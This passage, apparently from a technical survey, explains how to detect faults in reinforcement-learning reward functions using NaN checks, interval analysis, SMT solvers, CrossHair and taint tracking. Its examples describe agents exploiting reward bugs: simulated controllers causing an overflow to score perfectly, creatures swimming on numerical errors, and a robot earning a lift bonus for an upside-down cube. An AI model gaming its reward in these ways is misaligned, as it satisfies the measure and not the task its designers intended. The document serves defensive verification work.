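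Library developers don't always consider a NaN a bug. *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (2024) describes a TensorFlow activation function that returned NaN for a complex input containing infinity, even though its formula and an equivalent function suggested a different result. TensorFlow's developers rejected the bug report, possibly because they consider NaN a reasonable output for an infinite input.

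### How a bad value spreads

What happens next depends on the code that handles the reward. The table shows some common operations in Python and NumPy.

| Operation | r is ∞ | r is NaN |
|---|---|---|
| `r > 105` | true | false |
| `np.clip(r, 0, 105)` | 105 | NaN |
| `max(0, min(r, 105))` | 105 | 0 |
| `max(min(105, r), 0)` | 105 | 105 |
| `np.mean` over a batch containing r | ∞ | NaN |
| `np.nan_to_num(r)`, 32-bit | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0 |

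(The mean is infinite only if the batch contains no NaN and no −∞.)

Every comparison with NaN is false except "not equal", so an alarm written as `if r > 105` misses NaN. Writing `if not r <= 105` catches it. Python's `min` and `max` keep their first argument unless a later one compares as smaller or larger, so their result can depend on argument order when a value is NaN. As a result, two clamps that look equivalent can turn NaN into opposite extremes, one returning the lowest reward and the other the highest.

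Many training programs run thousands of simulations in parallel and rescale the rewards by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If one reward is infinite, the mean is infinite, and subtracting it from that reward gives ∞ − ∞, which is NaN. The standard deviation is then NaN, and so is every rescaled reward in the batch. One update with these rewards can turn all the agent's weights into NaN. Multiplying the infinite reward by zero does not remove it, because 0 × ∞ is also NaN.

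Replacement functions such as `nan_to_num`, which PyTorch and JAX also provide, prevent the crash. By default they turn infinity into the largest finite number, so the robot would receive a reward of 3.4 × 10³⁸ for letting its hand coast with the motors off. Adding two such rewards gives infinity again. Replacing NaN with 0 can also distort the reward. In tasks that subtract 1 point per step until the agent finishes, a step whose NaN is replaced with 0 scores higher than any ordinary step.

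An unhandled infinite reward usually ruins the training run quickly, so someone investigates. Clipping or replacing the infinite value leaves a very high finite reward, which the agent can learn to seek.

### An overflow that earned a perfect score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a simulation in which causing an overflow could improve a candidate's score. In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-scoring candidates, to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Candidates scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

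Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This happened because the simulator miscalculated the force when the hook catches the cable. When the force was enormous, the calculation overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero, which counted as no stress and earned a perfect score.

The anecdote describes a floating-point overflow, but under IEEE 754 the force would have become infinite, which should be the worst possible score. Starting again from zero after passing the maximum is typical of fixed-width integers, so the simulator may have converted the force to an integer. Monniaux points out that converting a NaN to an integer gives an undefined result.

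The same collection describes Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures, which exploited a different numerical error. The simulator calculated motion with a simple method whose errors accumulated during fast movement. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly, gained energy from these errors and swam at unrealistic speeds. A check for infinity or NaN would not have caught the problem, because every number was finite. Both cases come from evolutionary search, but reinforcement learning also favours behaviour that scores well, so a similar fault in a reward could have the same effect.

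### Proofs about floating-point code

A sound analyser can rule out special values before the program runs. Miné's *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* treats rounding as acceptable, but overflow, division by zero and invalid operations as errors that halt the program. Its interval rules report a possible error whenever a divisor's range contains 0, so they flag `v / e`.

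More precise domains, such as octagons, rely on algebra that rounding breaks. Miné's solution is to replace each floating-point expression with a linear expression over exact real numbers whose coefficients are intervals wide enough to cover the rounding. For 32-bit x and y, the floating-point sum of x and y becomes

[1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³] · (x + y) + [−m, m]

where m is the smallest positive number in the format. The first interval covers rounding errors that grow with the numbers, and the second covers results too close to 0 to store accurately. A domain designed for real numbers can then work on the expression.

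Linear forms also simplify expressions that repeat a variable. If x is in [0, 1], the interval rules give [−0.25, 1] for x − 0.25x. The linear form combines the two terms into roughly 0.75x and gives a range only slightly wider than [0, 0.75].

Miné gives the example of a rate limiter, a loop in which the output follows an input between −128 and 128 but changes by at most 16 per step. With intervals, the computed bounds on the output grow by 16 on each pass, so the analyser eventually reports a possible overflow. Octagons keep the bounds within [−136, 136] for any number of passes, close to the true range of [−128, 128].

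Miné tested the method on a 132,000-line C program from an aircraft's control system. Plain intervals gave 922 alarms. Adding linear forms reduced these to 825, and adding octagons reduced them to 639. Adding a domain for digital filters, which compute each value from earlier ones, left 6 alarms. The analysis time rose from 27 minutes to 76. Changing three lines of the program could remove the remaining alarms without affecting the program's behavior.

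In Miné's model, a program halts on an error such as overflow or division by zero, whereas array libraries continue running. This makes no difference if the analyser raises no alarm, because no infinity or not-a-number value can then arise. After an alarm, however, the analyser assumes that the variable holds a finite number, so its later bounds do not cover the infinity that NumPy would pass on.

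A proof can also fail because the computer's arithmetic differs slightly from what the source code describes. Monniaux explains that C programs on older Intel processors may keep intermediate results in 80-bit registers and round them only when storing them in memory. The compiler decides which results stay in registers, so adding a line that logs a value can change the program's output. A test such as x < 1 can be true at one point and false later, although the program never changes x. Compilers for newer Intel processors generally avoid these registers, but some compilers reorder sums, which also changes the rounding.

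GCC, a widely used C compiler, has a "fast math" option that lets the compiler assume infinity and NaN never occur, so it may delete code that checks for them. Comparisons in Python libraries can also give unexpected results. If h is the 32-bit number nearest to 0.05, `h > 0.05` is true in NumPy 1 and false in NumPy 2, because NumPy 2 rounds the constant to 32 bits before comparing.

Rounding interval endpoints outward keeps Miné's bounds valid whatever rounding the program uses, and even if the processor computes more precisely than the analyser, but not if it computes less precisely.

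Other tools bound the rounding error itself. Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, writes that these tools tend to overestimate the error, mostly handle code without loops or branches, and struggle beyond a few hundred operations. For the original cube reward in single precision, rounding changes the result by at most a few times 10⁻⁵ within either branch. But if rounding changes the outcome of the test on h, the reward changes by 10.

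### Detectors for machine learning code

Researchers have built several tools that detect numerical errors in machine learning programs. They evaluated these tools on neural networks, not reward functions, though both use the same array operations.

*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (2020) introduced DEBAR, a static analyser that divides each array into blocks, keeps one interval per block and tracks linear relations between values. It found every known bug in its first test set with no false alarms, taking about two seconds per network.

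DEBAR did worse on a later benchmark of 63 programs with 79 known defects. It found 48 of them (61% recall) and gave 12 false alarms (80% precision). In *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the missed defects were in PyTorch programs, whose sequence of operations can change from run to run. Their tool, RANUM, found all 79 defects. It uses finer intervals for values that control loops or select array elements.

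GRIST searches for a failing input instead. It starts from the program's usual input and weights, then follows gradients to push an operation towards an invalid value, such as a logarithm's input towards 0. Li and colleagues ran GRIST ten times on each defect, and it triggered a failure in 766 of the 790 runs. Random sampling alone succeeded in 760. RANUM, which samples at random first and then follows gradients from the most promising sample, succeeded in all 790 and was about 17 times as fast as GRIST. Random sampling is therefore a sensible first step for a short reward function, if it includes the ends of the input ranges, where e is exactly 0.

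A failure that uses arbitrary weights might never occur in a trained network, so RANUM also looks for a training example that would produce those weights. It succeeded in 93% of runs. It sometimes failed on six defects, two of which were divisions that went wrong only when the divisor was very close to 0.

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that GRIST's evaluation had no corrected programs for comparison, and that the published files for DEBAR contain only faulty networks. It is therefore hard to tell from this data how often the tools would raise alarms on correct code. Li and colleagues located the source repositories for 53 of the 79 defects and judged that 13 needed no fix, for example because the program always used the same weights or the failure was extremely unlikely.

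RANUM's list of dangerous operations also has gaps. It includes division, powers, square roots, exponentials and logarithms, but not addition or multiplication, so RANUM would miss the running total that overflows in half precision. For division, RANUM checks only whether the divisor is close to 0, although the quotient can overflow with a somewhat larger divisor if the numerator is large enough.

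RANUM can also suggest a fix, usually to clip an operation's input to a safe range. For 37 of the 40 defects that needed fixing, Li and colleagues judged its suggestion at least as good as the developers' own. The 37 include defects for which the developers had offered no fix. However, clipping can prevent a numerical error without making the reward safe. Replacing `v / e` with `v / max(e, 0.000001)` removes the division by zero, but the robot can then earn 3,000,000 for moving quickly with almost no effort. The original "+ 1" prevents both the division by zero and the extremely large reward.

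Newer tools look for more than infinity and NaN. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) replaces GRIST's handwritten error conditions with automatically generated ones that guide the search for inputs. It applies six ways of recognising a wrong result to 25 numerically unstable functions. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) studies 397 confirmed bug reports and presents a preliminary tool that varies inputs and checks the outputs. Faults in GPU libraries can affect a reward even if its designers' own code is correct.

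### Checks while the program runs

The simplest defence is to test each reward with `math.isfinite(r)`, which returns false for infinities and NaN, and to stop training if the test fails. This check works with any simulator, needs no input ranges, and raises an alarm only when a non-finite reward has occurred. It must run before any clipping, replacement or averaging, and it should save the inputs so that someone can reproduce the failure.

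Libraries can help locate the faulty operation. NumPy can raise errors instead of warnings, and JAX has a debugging mode that stops when an operation produces a NaN. PyTorch's anomaly detection checks gradients for NaNs, so it can miss a bad reward until it reaches the training calculation.

*Abstract Compilation for Verification of Numerical Accuracy Properties* (Jacquemin, Maurica and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches. Its tool runs a C program on real inputs but replaces each floating-point number with a description that includes its possible rounding error. If that error could change which branch the program takes, the tool follows both branches. It could reveal, for example, that a cube's height is too close to 5 cm to tell whether the bonus is due. The tool assumes that infinity and NaN do not occur, so designers would still need a separate check for them.

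A run-time check catches an error only once the agent reaches a state that triggers it. In the altered cube reward, it would catch the 0/0 on the first step of an episode that starts at rest. A NaN that appears only when the gripper is almost perfectly aligned might not occur until late in training, when the agent has become good at the task.

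## Finding high-reward inputs with symbolic execution and constraint solvers

Symbolic execution, unlike a run-time check, can find a bad input before training, using only the code and the input ranges. It runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, which produces a formula for each path through the code. A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy the formula. *Symbolic Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online software testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, treats a program as a system of equations linking outputs to inputs, so one can solve for the inputs that produce a particular output.

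### From code to formulas

As it goes through the code, the tool records the current value of each variable as an expression in the input symbols. It also records the path condition, which is the constraint that inputs must meet for the program to take this route. *Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules for a small language. An assignment changes the expressions but not the path condition. An "if" splits the run into two copies, where one adds the test to its path condition and the other adds the test's negation. A random draw introduces a new symbol for the unknown result.

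In the cube reward, the first line sets r to the expression 1/(d + 0.01) + v/(e + 1), with no path condition yet. The run forks at the test on h and ends with two formulas:

```
path 1:  h > 0.05     r = 1/(d + 0.01) + v/(e + 1) + 10
path 2:  h <= 0.05    r = 1/(d + 0.01) + v/(e + 1)
```

Every permitted input satisfies exactly one of the two path conditions. Interval analysis merges the paths at the return statement, but symbolic execution can keep them separate, which avoids some false alarms. In Monniaux's program, where x is 1 or −1 and a later line tests whether x is 0, two of the four paths require 1 = 0 or −1 = 0. The solver finds that no input can follow those two paths, so the tool drops them.

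### A witness above 105

The solver is usually a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. One part chooses which conditions to make true, and another checks whether any numbers can meet those conditions together. To look for a reward above 105, the tool adds r > 105 and the four input ranges to the formula for each path.

Path 2 has no solution, because its two terms add up to at most 103. For path 1, the solver returns a witness, an input that satisfies the whole formula. One possible witness is d = 0, h = 0.06, v = 0 and e = 0, which gives a reward of 100 + 0 + 10 = 110. The function really does return 110 for this input, although the robot may never be able to enter such a state.

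The designers can easily add extra facts as conditions, such as the earlier inequality between effort and speed, e ≥ 2v. Analysis with polyhedra could use this fact only after someone had proposed the number 3/7, but a solver that handles products can use it directly to prove that no input gives a reward above 110.43.

The designers can also look for rewards that are high for the situation. They might specify that the hand is still, the cube is at least half a metre from the goal and the reward is above 5. The solver may then return d = 0.5, v = 0, e = 0 and h = 0.06, which gives a reward of 11.96. The upside-down cube produces this input, but a person still has to recognise that.

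### Finding the maximum

A witness above 105 may not be the worst case. The simplest way to find the maximum is to raise the threshold until the solver finds no witness. Each new witness might exceed the last only slightly, so it is quicker to query the midpoint between the best reward found and a known upper bound, which at least halves the gap each time. For the cube reward, the best witness gives 110 and interval analysis gives an upper bound of 113. A query for more than 111.5 might return v = 2 and e = 0, which give 112. A query for more than 112.5 might then return v = 3 and e = 0, which give 113, the upper bound. Ten halvings would reduce any starting gap about a thousandfold.

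Optimising solvers automate this search. Two well-known ones are νZ, which is part of Microsoft Research's solver Z3, and OptiMathSAT, from the University of Trento. They are at their best with linear objectives, so consider a linear version of the cube reward:

r = 100 − 50d + v − 0.02e, plus 10 if h > 0.05

An optimising solver might first choose the path without the bonus. Finding the maximum on a single path is an ordinary linear programming problem, which fast exact methods can solve, and on this path the maximum is 103. The solver then adds the condition r > 103, which only the bonus path can meet, and finds a maximum of 113 there. No solution remains after it adds r > 113, so 113 is the overall maximum. The designers don't need to supply a threshold, and the solver doesn't need to step through the values in between.

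The original reward divides by d + 0.01 and e + 1, so it is not linear, and an optimising solver may fail to prove that it has found the maximum. Raising the threshold works with any solver that can decide the individual queries. OptiMathSAT can also optimise floating-point expressions, but the resulting formulas are harder to solve.

### Which arithmetic a solver can decide

Whether a solver can always reach an answer depends on the arithmetic in the formula.

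| Arithmetic | Where rewards use it | Does a method exist that always decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, real numbers | weighted sums of distances and flags | yes |
| Polynomial, real numbers | squares, products, most divisions | yes, but it can be very slow |
| Polynomial, unlimited whole numbers | products of counters | no |
| Fixed-width floating point | the code as it runs | yes, but it can be very slow |
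| Real numbers with exp | bonuses that fade smoothly with error | unknown |
| Real numbers with sine | joint angles | no |

The cube reward belongs in the second row. Both denominators are positive, so multiplying by them turns the condition r > 105 on path 1 into a polynomial inequality:

(e + 1) + v(d + 0.01) > 95(d + 0.01)(e + 1)

Alfred Tarski proved in the first half of the twentieth century that an algorithm can decide every formula of this kind over the real numbers. The running time of the standard method can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is practical for four variables but may be too slow for forty.

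Floating-point formulas are decidable because each variable has finitely many values. Many solvers translate every operation into a circuit of true-or-false variables, similar to a processor's adder or divider. Collavizza and colleagues mention a solver that needs thousands of these variables for one equation. The company Galois, whose tool GREASE analyses compiled programs, reports that solver speed varies unpredictably between problems and gets worse with heavy use of floating-point values or non-linear arithmetic. Robotics rewards tend to contain both.

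Sine makes the general problem undecidable because sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is an integer. Formulas with sine can therefore express polynomial equations over the integers, which no algorithm can solve in every case. This argument requires x to be unbounded. Joint angles are bounded, but ordinary solvers may still fail to solve formulas that contain their sines. Whether the problem is decidable with the exponential function instead of sine is an open question posed by Tarski. Solvers' standard floating-point arithmetic includes square roots but not exp or sine, and mathematical libraries can round these two functions differently.

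### Delta-complete solving

A delta-complete solver can handle functions such as exp and sine by allowing a small error δ, which the user chooses. The best-known example is dReal, which Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke introduced in 2013. It reports either that the formula has no solution or that a version of the formula with every inequality loosened by δ has one.

The solver starts from the box of all permitted inputs and applies interval rules like those of abstract interpretation. It discards any part of the box where the rules prove the formula false, splits what remains and repeats. If no boxes are left, the formula has no solution. If the rules still can't exclude a box once it is so small that the possible error is below δ, the solver returns that box. Each input needs a bounded range, which designers usually know.

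Suppose δ is 0.001 and the designers want to know whether exp(−x²) can exceed 1. It can't, but dReal may return a small interval around x = 0, where the value is above 0.999 and so satisfies the inequality loosened by δ. If the designers set the limit at 1.01, even the loosened inequality has no solution, and dReal must return "unsat". The limit therefore needs to be more than δ above the true maximum. Ghaffari and colleagues used Z3 for most of their formulas and dReal for those with non-linear functions such as sine.

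### What an answer proves about the running code

A witness, meaning an input that the solver finds, is easy to check by running the reward code on it. A solver that works with real numbers may return a value such as 1/3, which the computer has to round before running the code. If the code still returns more than 105, the fault is real whatever arithmetic the solver used. An answer of "no solution" is harder to apply to the code, because it was derived for exact numbers and the code uses rounded ones.

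| Arithmetic in the solver | A witness | "No solution" |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point that matches the code | the code returns this reward | no input on the explored paths gives such a reward |
| Exact real numbers | a candidate to run through the code | true of the formula, but rounding may take the code past the limit |
| Real numbers with error δ | a candidate that may fall short of the limit | the same as for exact real numbers |

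The triangle program from the previous section, where rounding makes the number under a square root negative, is an example of the second row. Designers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit. On path 2 of the cube reward, the exact maximum is 103, which leaves ample room for rounding error below 105.

Special values need separate queries, because NaN never satisfies r > 105 and so a query for that condition cannot find inputs that produce it. In the standard input language for SMT solvers, dividing a real number by zero can give any value, so without the "+ 1" in the reward, the solver could return witnesses that the code does not reproduce.

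Collavizza and colleagues measured how well a solver finds floating-point faults. They asked 11 questions about whether an output in six small C programs could leave its expected range. Seven of the questions had a failing input. Their best search strategy answered all 11, taking about 30 seconds on the slowest. Whenever it split a variable's range, it tried the lowest, highest and middle values before the numbers between them. A faster version that tried only those three values found four of the seven failing inputs.

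Random testing found failing inputs within milliseconds when a program had one input, but found none in three minutes when a program had three inputs. Rounding faults can occupy a tiny part of the input space, which favours the solver. The fault in the cube reward occupies a much larger part. About one uniformly random input in 4,000 earns more than 105, so random testing would find the fault almost at once. The solver also proves that path 2 never exceeds the limit.

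### Paths, loops and opaque calls

Twenty independent "if" statements give more than a million paths. Ghaffari and colleagues note that the tool has to call the solver at every branch. In practice, users limit how deep the tool explores. A "no solution" result then covers only the paths within that limit.

Loops have the same effect. Each step of a 100-step episode with the cube reward can take either branch, so the episode has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. A tool can avoid forking by writing the bonus as a conditional expression, "10 if h > 0.05, otherwise 0", which leaves a single long formula. But the formula still contains these combinations, and the solver may have to work through many of them.

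If a loop has no fixed limit on its passes, the tool unrolls it by copying its body a chosen number of times. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each object in a bin and the tool unrolls the counting loop ten times. It finds no reward above 10, but a bin with 11 objects earns 11. The tool can catch this mistake by having the solver check whether an eleventh pass is possible. Collavizza and colleagues' program therefore has three possible results: a failing input, a proof that none exists because the search found none and the loops cannot run past the limit, or an inconclusive answer.

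The tool may be unable to turn calls to a simulator, a compiled library or a neural network into formulas. One option is to replace the call's result with a new symbol that can take any value in a given range, such as 0 to 1 for a network that estimates the probability that the gripper holds the cube. A proof that the reward stays below 105 is then still valid, but a witness may depend on a probability that the network never outputs. Another option is to run the call on particular numbers and use the result, which gives real witnesses but no proof about other numbers. A third is to write a simplified replacement for the function, but the answer is then only as accurate as the replacement. GREASE skips calls it cannot analyse unless the user supplies such a replacement.

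Sometimes the solver runs out of time. According to Galois, GREASE then reports a timeout and gives no further results for that function. A timeout is not evidence that the reward is safe, but a summary that counts only witnesses could make the timed-out function look as if it had passed.

### Concolic execution and CrossHair

Concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic", runs the program on ordinary numbers and records the path condition as it goes. If the first input to the cube reward is d = 1, v = 1, e = 1 and h = 0.02, the run skips the bonus and records h ≤ 0.05. The tool negates that condition, the solver returns h = 0.06, and a second run takes the other path. If the designers add their alarm to the code as `if r > 105`, the tool treats it as another branch, and the solver looks for an input that triggers it. When the program calls code that the tool can't analyze, the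 run continues with the number that the call returned.

CrossHair, an open-source tool for Python, uses a variation of this method. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, the tool calls the function repeatedly with objects that behave like numbers, strings or lists but contain Z3 expressions. Adding 1 to such an object produces another object with a longer expression. Python needs a definite true or false at an "if", so the object calls Z3 to check which outcomes the path so far permits. If only one is possible, CrossHair takes it. Otherwise it picks one at random, adds the choice to the path condition and records it so that later runs can choose differently. Unlike ordinary concolic execution, which starts from concrete numbers, CrossHair doesn't choose any until the code needs them.

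To check the cube reward, the designers would add the input ranges and the limit as a comment at the top of the function:

```
def reward(d: float, v: float, e: float, h: float) -> float:
    """
    pre: 0 <= d <= 2 and 0 <= v <= 3
    pre: 0 <= e <= 50 and 0 <= h <= 1
    post: __return__ <= 105
    """
```

CrossHair then searches for an input that breaks the last line or causes an exception. CrossHair's *Limitations* page warns that finding no such input does not prove the property. It also says the function must be deterministic, so a reward that adds random noise would need to fix the seed or take the noise as an input. The function must also be at the top level of its file, not nested inside another function. CrossHair runs the code with arguments it chooses, so it would be unsafe to use on a reward function that also moves a physical robot.

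The imitation objects work only while the code treats them like Python values. CrossHair's developers list compiled code as one of the hard cases, and NumPy and most physics simulators consist largely of compiled code. A reward written in plain arithmetic, with the simulator's outputs as arguments, is therefore much better suited to this method than one that calls the simulator.

CrossHair's *The Details* describes separate time limits for each property and each path. If the user sets only the property limit, the path limit is its square root in seconds, so a property limit of 100 seconds allows 10 seconds per path. Recent work has made better use of that time by cutting CrossHair's solver calls from about two per new branch to about one.

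Errors in a symbolic execution tool can cause both false alarms and missed faults. CrossHair's developers fixed a false alarm involving Python's `map()` function. They also fixed a bug in CrossHair's plug-in for Hypothesis, a Python testing library, that could make the tool wrongly declare a property verified. Running a witness through the original function exposes false alarms but not missed faults.

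### A driving reward modelled as automata

Symbolic execution starts from finished code. Another approach is to write the reward as a model that a tool can check exhaustively, then generate the code from it. Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues did this in *MOVEMO* for a simulated racing car in TORCS, an open-source driving simulator. They described the reward as six automata with 21 states in total. Each automaton has states for situations such as "centre of the road" or "damaged", rules for moving between them, and a reward for each state.

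The team checked the diagrams with UPPAAL, a model checker, which explores every combination of states and input values in a model. They made the number of combinations finite by giving each simulator signal a minimum, a maximum and a step size. When a property fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample, much like a solver's witness.

Mallozzi and colleagues publish two of the properties they checked. The first requires the speed reward to be negative when the car is on a straight road and more than 10 km/h below its target speed. They describe it as a rule about deviating from the target, but the formula covers only cars that are too slow. If the target is 100 km/h, a car driving at 150 km/h could earn a positive speed reward without violating the property.

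The second property should guarantee a positive total reward when the car is in the centre of a straight road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of the target speed. As printed, the formula requires the speed error to be below 10 and the car to be more than 10 km/h below the target. If "speed error" means the distance from the target, no state meets both conditions, and the property is true whatever the reward is. This may be only a misprint, but a model checker would report such a property as true, so designers should also check that the situation a property describes can occur.

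The checks helped the team fix mistakes in the reward, but the paper doesn't describe the mistakes or say how many there were. It compares the finished reward with an earlier formula for the same car. Without opponents, agents trained with the new reward took an average of 2.1 hours to learn to complete 20 laps, compared with 3.4 hours for the earlier formula, and spent 84% of the time in the centre of the road, compared with 61%. With opponents, they were stuck 37% of the time, up from 30% with the earlier formula, although the new reward penalised being stuck. Because the comparison is between two different rewards, it can't show how much the checking contributed.

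A proof about a model is useful only if the code matches the model. Mallozzi and colleagues automatically translate the automata into a monitor, a Java program that tracks the car and supplies the rewards during training. If the translation is correct, this removes the risk that a programmer copies the model incorrectly. But the checker covered only values at fixed steps, while the simulator also produces values in between. If the model used speeds in steps of 5 km/h, for example, the checker would not detect a fault that occurred only between 91 and 94 km/h.

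### Symbolic execution of small environments

Ghaffari and colleagues applied symbolic execution to whole environment programs, including their rewards, to group states for learning algorithms. Simple learning algorithms keep a table with one row per state, which is impossible if positions and speeds vary continuously. Their tool, SymPar, puts two states in the same row if, for every action, both follow the same path through the code. It analyses Java programs, one environment step at a time.

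In their introductory example, a mouse moves on a 10 × 10 board. It earns 0 for reaching the cheese at (10, 2), −1,000 for stepping on a trap at (10, 1), and −1 for any other move. SymPar runs the movement code and then the reward code with the mouse's position as symbols and the action fixed. For the action "up", the path that ends at the cheese has the condition

y < 10 and x = 10 and y + 1 = 2

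The only solution is (10, 1), the trap, where the episode would already have ended. The formula is correct for a single step, but the move can't happen in the game. Ghaffari and colleagues mention that a constraint on reachable states could improve the starting positions they draw from such formulas, but did not use one in their examples.

The number of groups depends on the branches in the code, not the number of states. A maze gave 33 groups at both 10 × 10 and 1,000 × 1,000 squares. Reward queries should scale the same way, since a solver does not have to visit the squares one by one. On a 100 × 100 maze, agents that used SymPar's groups succeeded in 75% of training episodes, compared with 63% with a method that forms groups during training. The experiments measured learning speed and did not test for reward errors, so they show that symbolic execution can handle small environment programs,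 but not that it finds such errors.

SymPar did not help with cart pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, because the physics is one smooth formula with no branches, so every state falls into the same group. A single path is an advantage for a reward query because the solver has only one formula to consider, although in cart pole that formula contains sines and cosines.

SymSeed, a related tool from Ghaffari's *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses path conditions to generate starting states for training. The solver finds one state and action for each path. SymSeed drops the action and makes small random changes to the state to get more examples, because asking the solver for many solutions would be slow and solvers tend to return the same solution each time. Some training episodes then start from these states instead of random ones.

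In a task where a car must climb two steep slopes, agents that started this way earned more reward than agents with only random starts. Ghaffari also reports faster learning in a small office world that gives a reward only at the goal, but some of those comparisons rest on a single run. Starting from every branch could also help auditors, because a faulty bonus that random starts rarely trigger would appear in the first few episodes. Ghaffari measured only how well the agents learned, so these experiments don't show how many reward faults such starts would expose.

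## Tracing which simulator variables the reward reads

The reward code can receive the same four numbers for an upside-down cube on the table and a cube held 6 cm above the table, in which case both earn the same reward. Designers can find such gaps without a solver by listing the variables that can affect the reward and comparing them with the variables they intended to use.

Taint analysis can produce this list. Security engineers use it to follow data through a program from a source, where the data enters, to a sink, where its arrival matters. Facebook's *Pysa*, which introduces the company's open-source taint analyser for Python, gives web requests as a typical source and functions that execute code as a typical sink. In reward code, the sources are the simulator's variables and the sink is the number the code returns.

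### Explicit and implicit flow

In explicit flow, an assignment computes one value from another, as in `speed_term = v / (e + 1)`. In implicit flow, a variable decides which branch the program takes, and the branches assign different values. *SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026) treats a Python variable as sensitive if secret data reaches it through either kind of flow.

A taint tracker gives each source a label and gives each computed value the labels of everything that went into it. For the cube reward, it works like this:

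```
r = 1 / (d + 0.01) + v / (e + 1)     r has labels d, v, e
if h > 0.05:                         the branch has label h
    r = r + 10                       r has labels d, v, e, h
return r                             r has labels d, v, e, h
```

Where the two paths meet, the tracker takes the union of their labels. This is abstract interpretation again, with sets of labels instead of intervals. Loops are easier to handle than with intervals. The analysis needs no widening, because a set of labels stops growing once it contains every label.

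The height h affects the reward only through the branch condition, because the bonus is a constant. A tool that follows only explicit flow would report d, v and e but miss h, the variable that the robot exploits. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (Su, Navas and Gurfinkel, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for C programs. Reward code often contains thresholds, so designers should check that a tool follows branches before they rely on its list of variables.

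### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 to define what it means for one thing to have no effect on another. A variable does not interfere with the reward if changing it, while all other inputs stay fixed, never changes the reward. For h, the condition is

reward(d, v, e, h) = reward(d, v, e, h′) for all d, v, e, h and h′

This condition compares two runs, so no single run can violate it. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard check, self-composition, for processor designs. Self-composition takes two copies of the design, gives them the same values for every input except the one being tested, and uses a solver to search for inputs that make the outputs differ. For the cube reward, the solver might return d = 0.5, v = 0, e = 0, h = 0.02 and h′ = 0.06.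 The two copies then return 1.96 and 11.96, so h interferes. If h could never exceed 0.05, the solver would find no such pair, which would prove that h has no effect.

Random inputs can also reveal interference. If a tester draws h and h′ uniformly between 0 and 1 m, about one pair in ten falls on opposite sides of the threshold and gives two different rewards. A difference proves that h matters, but equal rewards prove nothing. (The comparison must treat two NaN results as equal.)

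A sound taint tracker, by contrast, lists every variable that affects the reward but may also list some that don't. The true list therefore includes every variable that random pairs have shown to matter, and only variables that the tracker lists. For the cube reward, both methods give d, v, e and h, so this list is exact.

### Why trackers report too much

A tracker can add a false label because its rule for an operation doesn't account for the actual values. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AND gate. If one input is 0, the output is 0 regardless of the other input, but a simple rule passes on the other input's label anyway. Similarly, in the cube reward, v/(e + 1) is 0 for every value of e while the hand isn't moving, but the tracker still reports e.

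Trackers also don't account for two values coming from the same input. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example s = a + b followed by t = s − b. Both steps pass on b's label, so t is marked as depending on b even though it equals a. Robot code might do this if it adds the table's height to convert a position to room coordinates and later subtracts it. In floating-point arithmetic, however, a very large b can still affect t, because a can be lost to rounding when b is added.

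In Fan and colleagues' experience, rules that ignore values cause most false labels. Precise rules avoid these but made simulation 144 times slower on the largest processor design they tested. Their method starts with simple rules and refines only those that lead to a false alarm. This reduced the average slowdown across all the designs from about 35 times to 1.8 times, without causing more false alarms than the precise rules.

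To identify a false alarm, they repeat the run with precise rules. If the label remains, they use a solver on the two-copy question. Designers could check a reward in the same order, using a solver only for variables they did not expect on the list.

### Static tracking, dynamic tracking and slicing

Static tracking analyses the code without running it and covers every path. Dynamic tracking attaches labels to real values while the program runs. It therefore identifies which branch the program took and which object each name refers to, but its result applies only to that run.

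A dynamic tracker must also account for code that did not run. *Extracting Clean Performance Models from Tainted Programs* (Copik, Wicki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function that squares a number only if an input c is not zero. When c is zero, the program skips that line, but the result still depends on c because a nonzero value would have changed it. The lifting bonus has the same structure. If the cube stays on the table during the run, a tracker that labels only the assignments that run will miss the reward's dependence on h.

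In Python, designers can easily do a simple form of dynamic tracking by passing the reward function an object that records the name of every variable the function reads. This would record h on both paths, because the code needs h to evaluate the condition. It would miss variables read only in a branch that the run did not take, and it would include variables read only for logging.

Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, works backwards from a result and keeps only the lines that can affect it. If the reward function also computed the cube's tilt and logged it, a slice from the return statement would leave out both lines, whereas a reviewer who found "tilt" in the file might assume that the reward uses it. The slice of the original function is the whole function. *PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) describes a framework that includes a backward solver for slicing Python programs.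 The framework can also print the route from a source to a sink, which helps a reader judge whether a reported dependence is real.

### The upside-down cube and the Lego brick

Designers would probably say that "lifted" should depend on the cube's contact with the table or the gripper's hold on the cube, but neither is among the variables the reward reads (d, v, e and h). Changing the condition to `h > 0.05 and not touching_table` would stop the robot from earning the bonus for an upside-down cube on the table.

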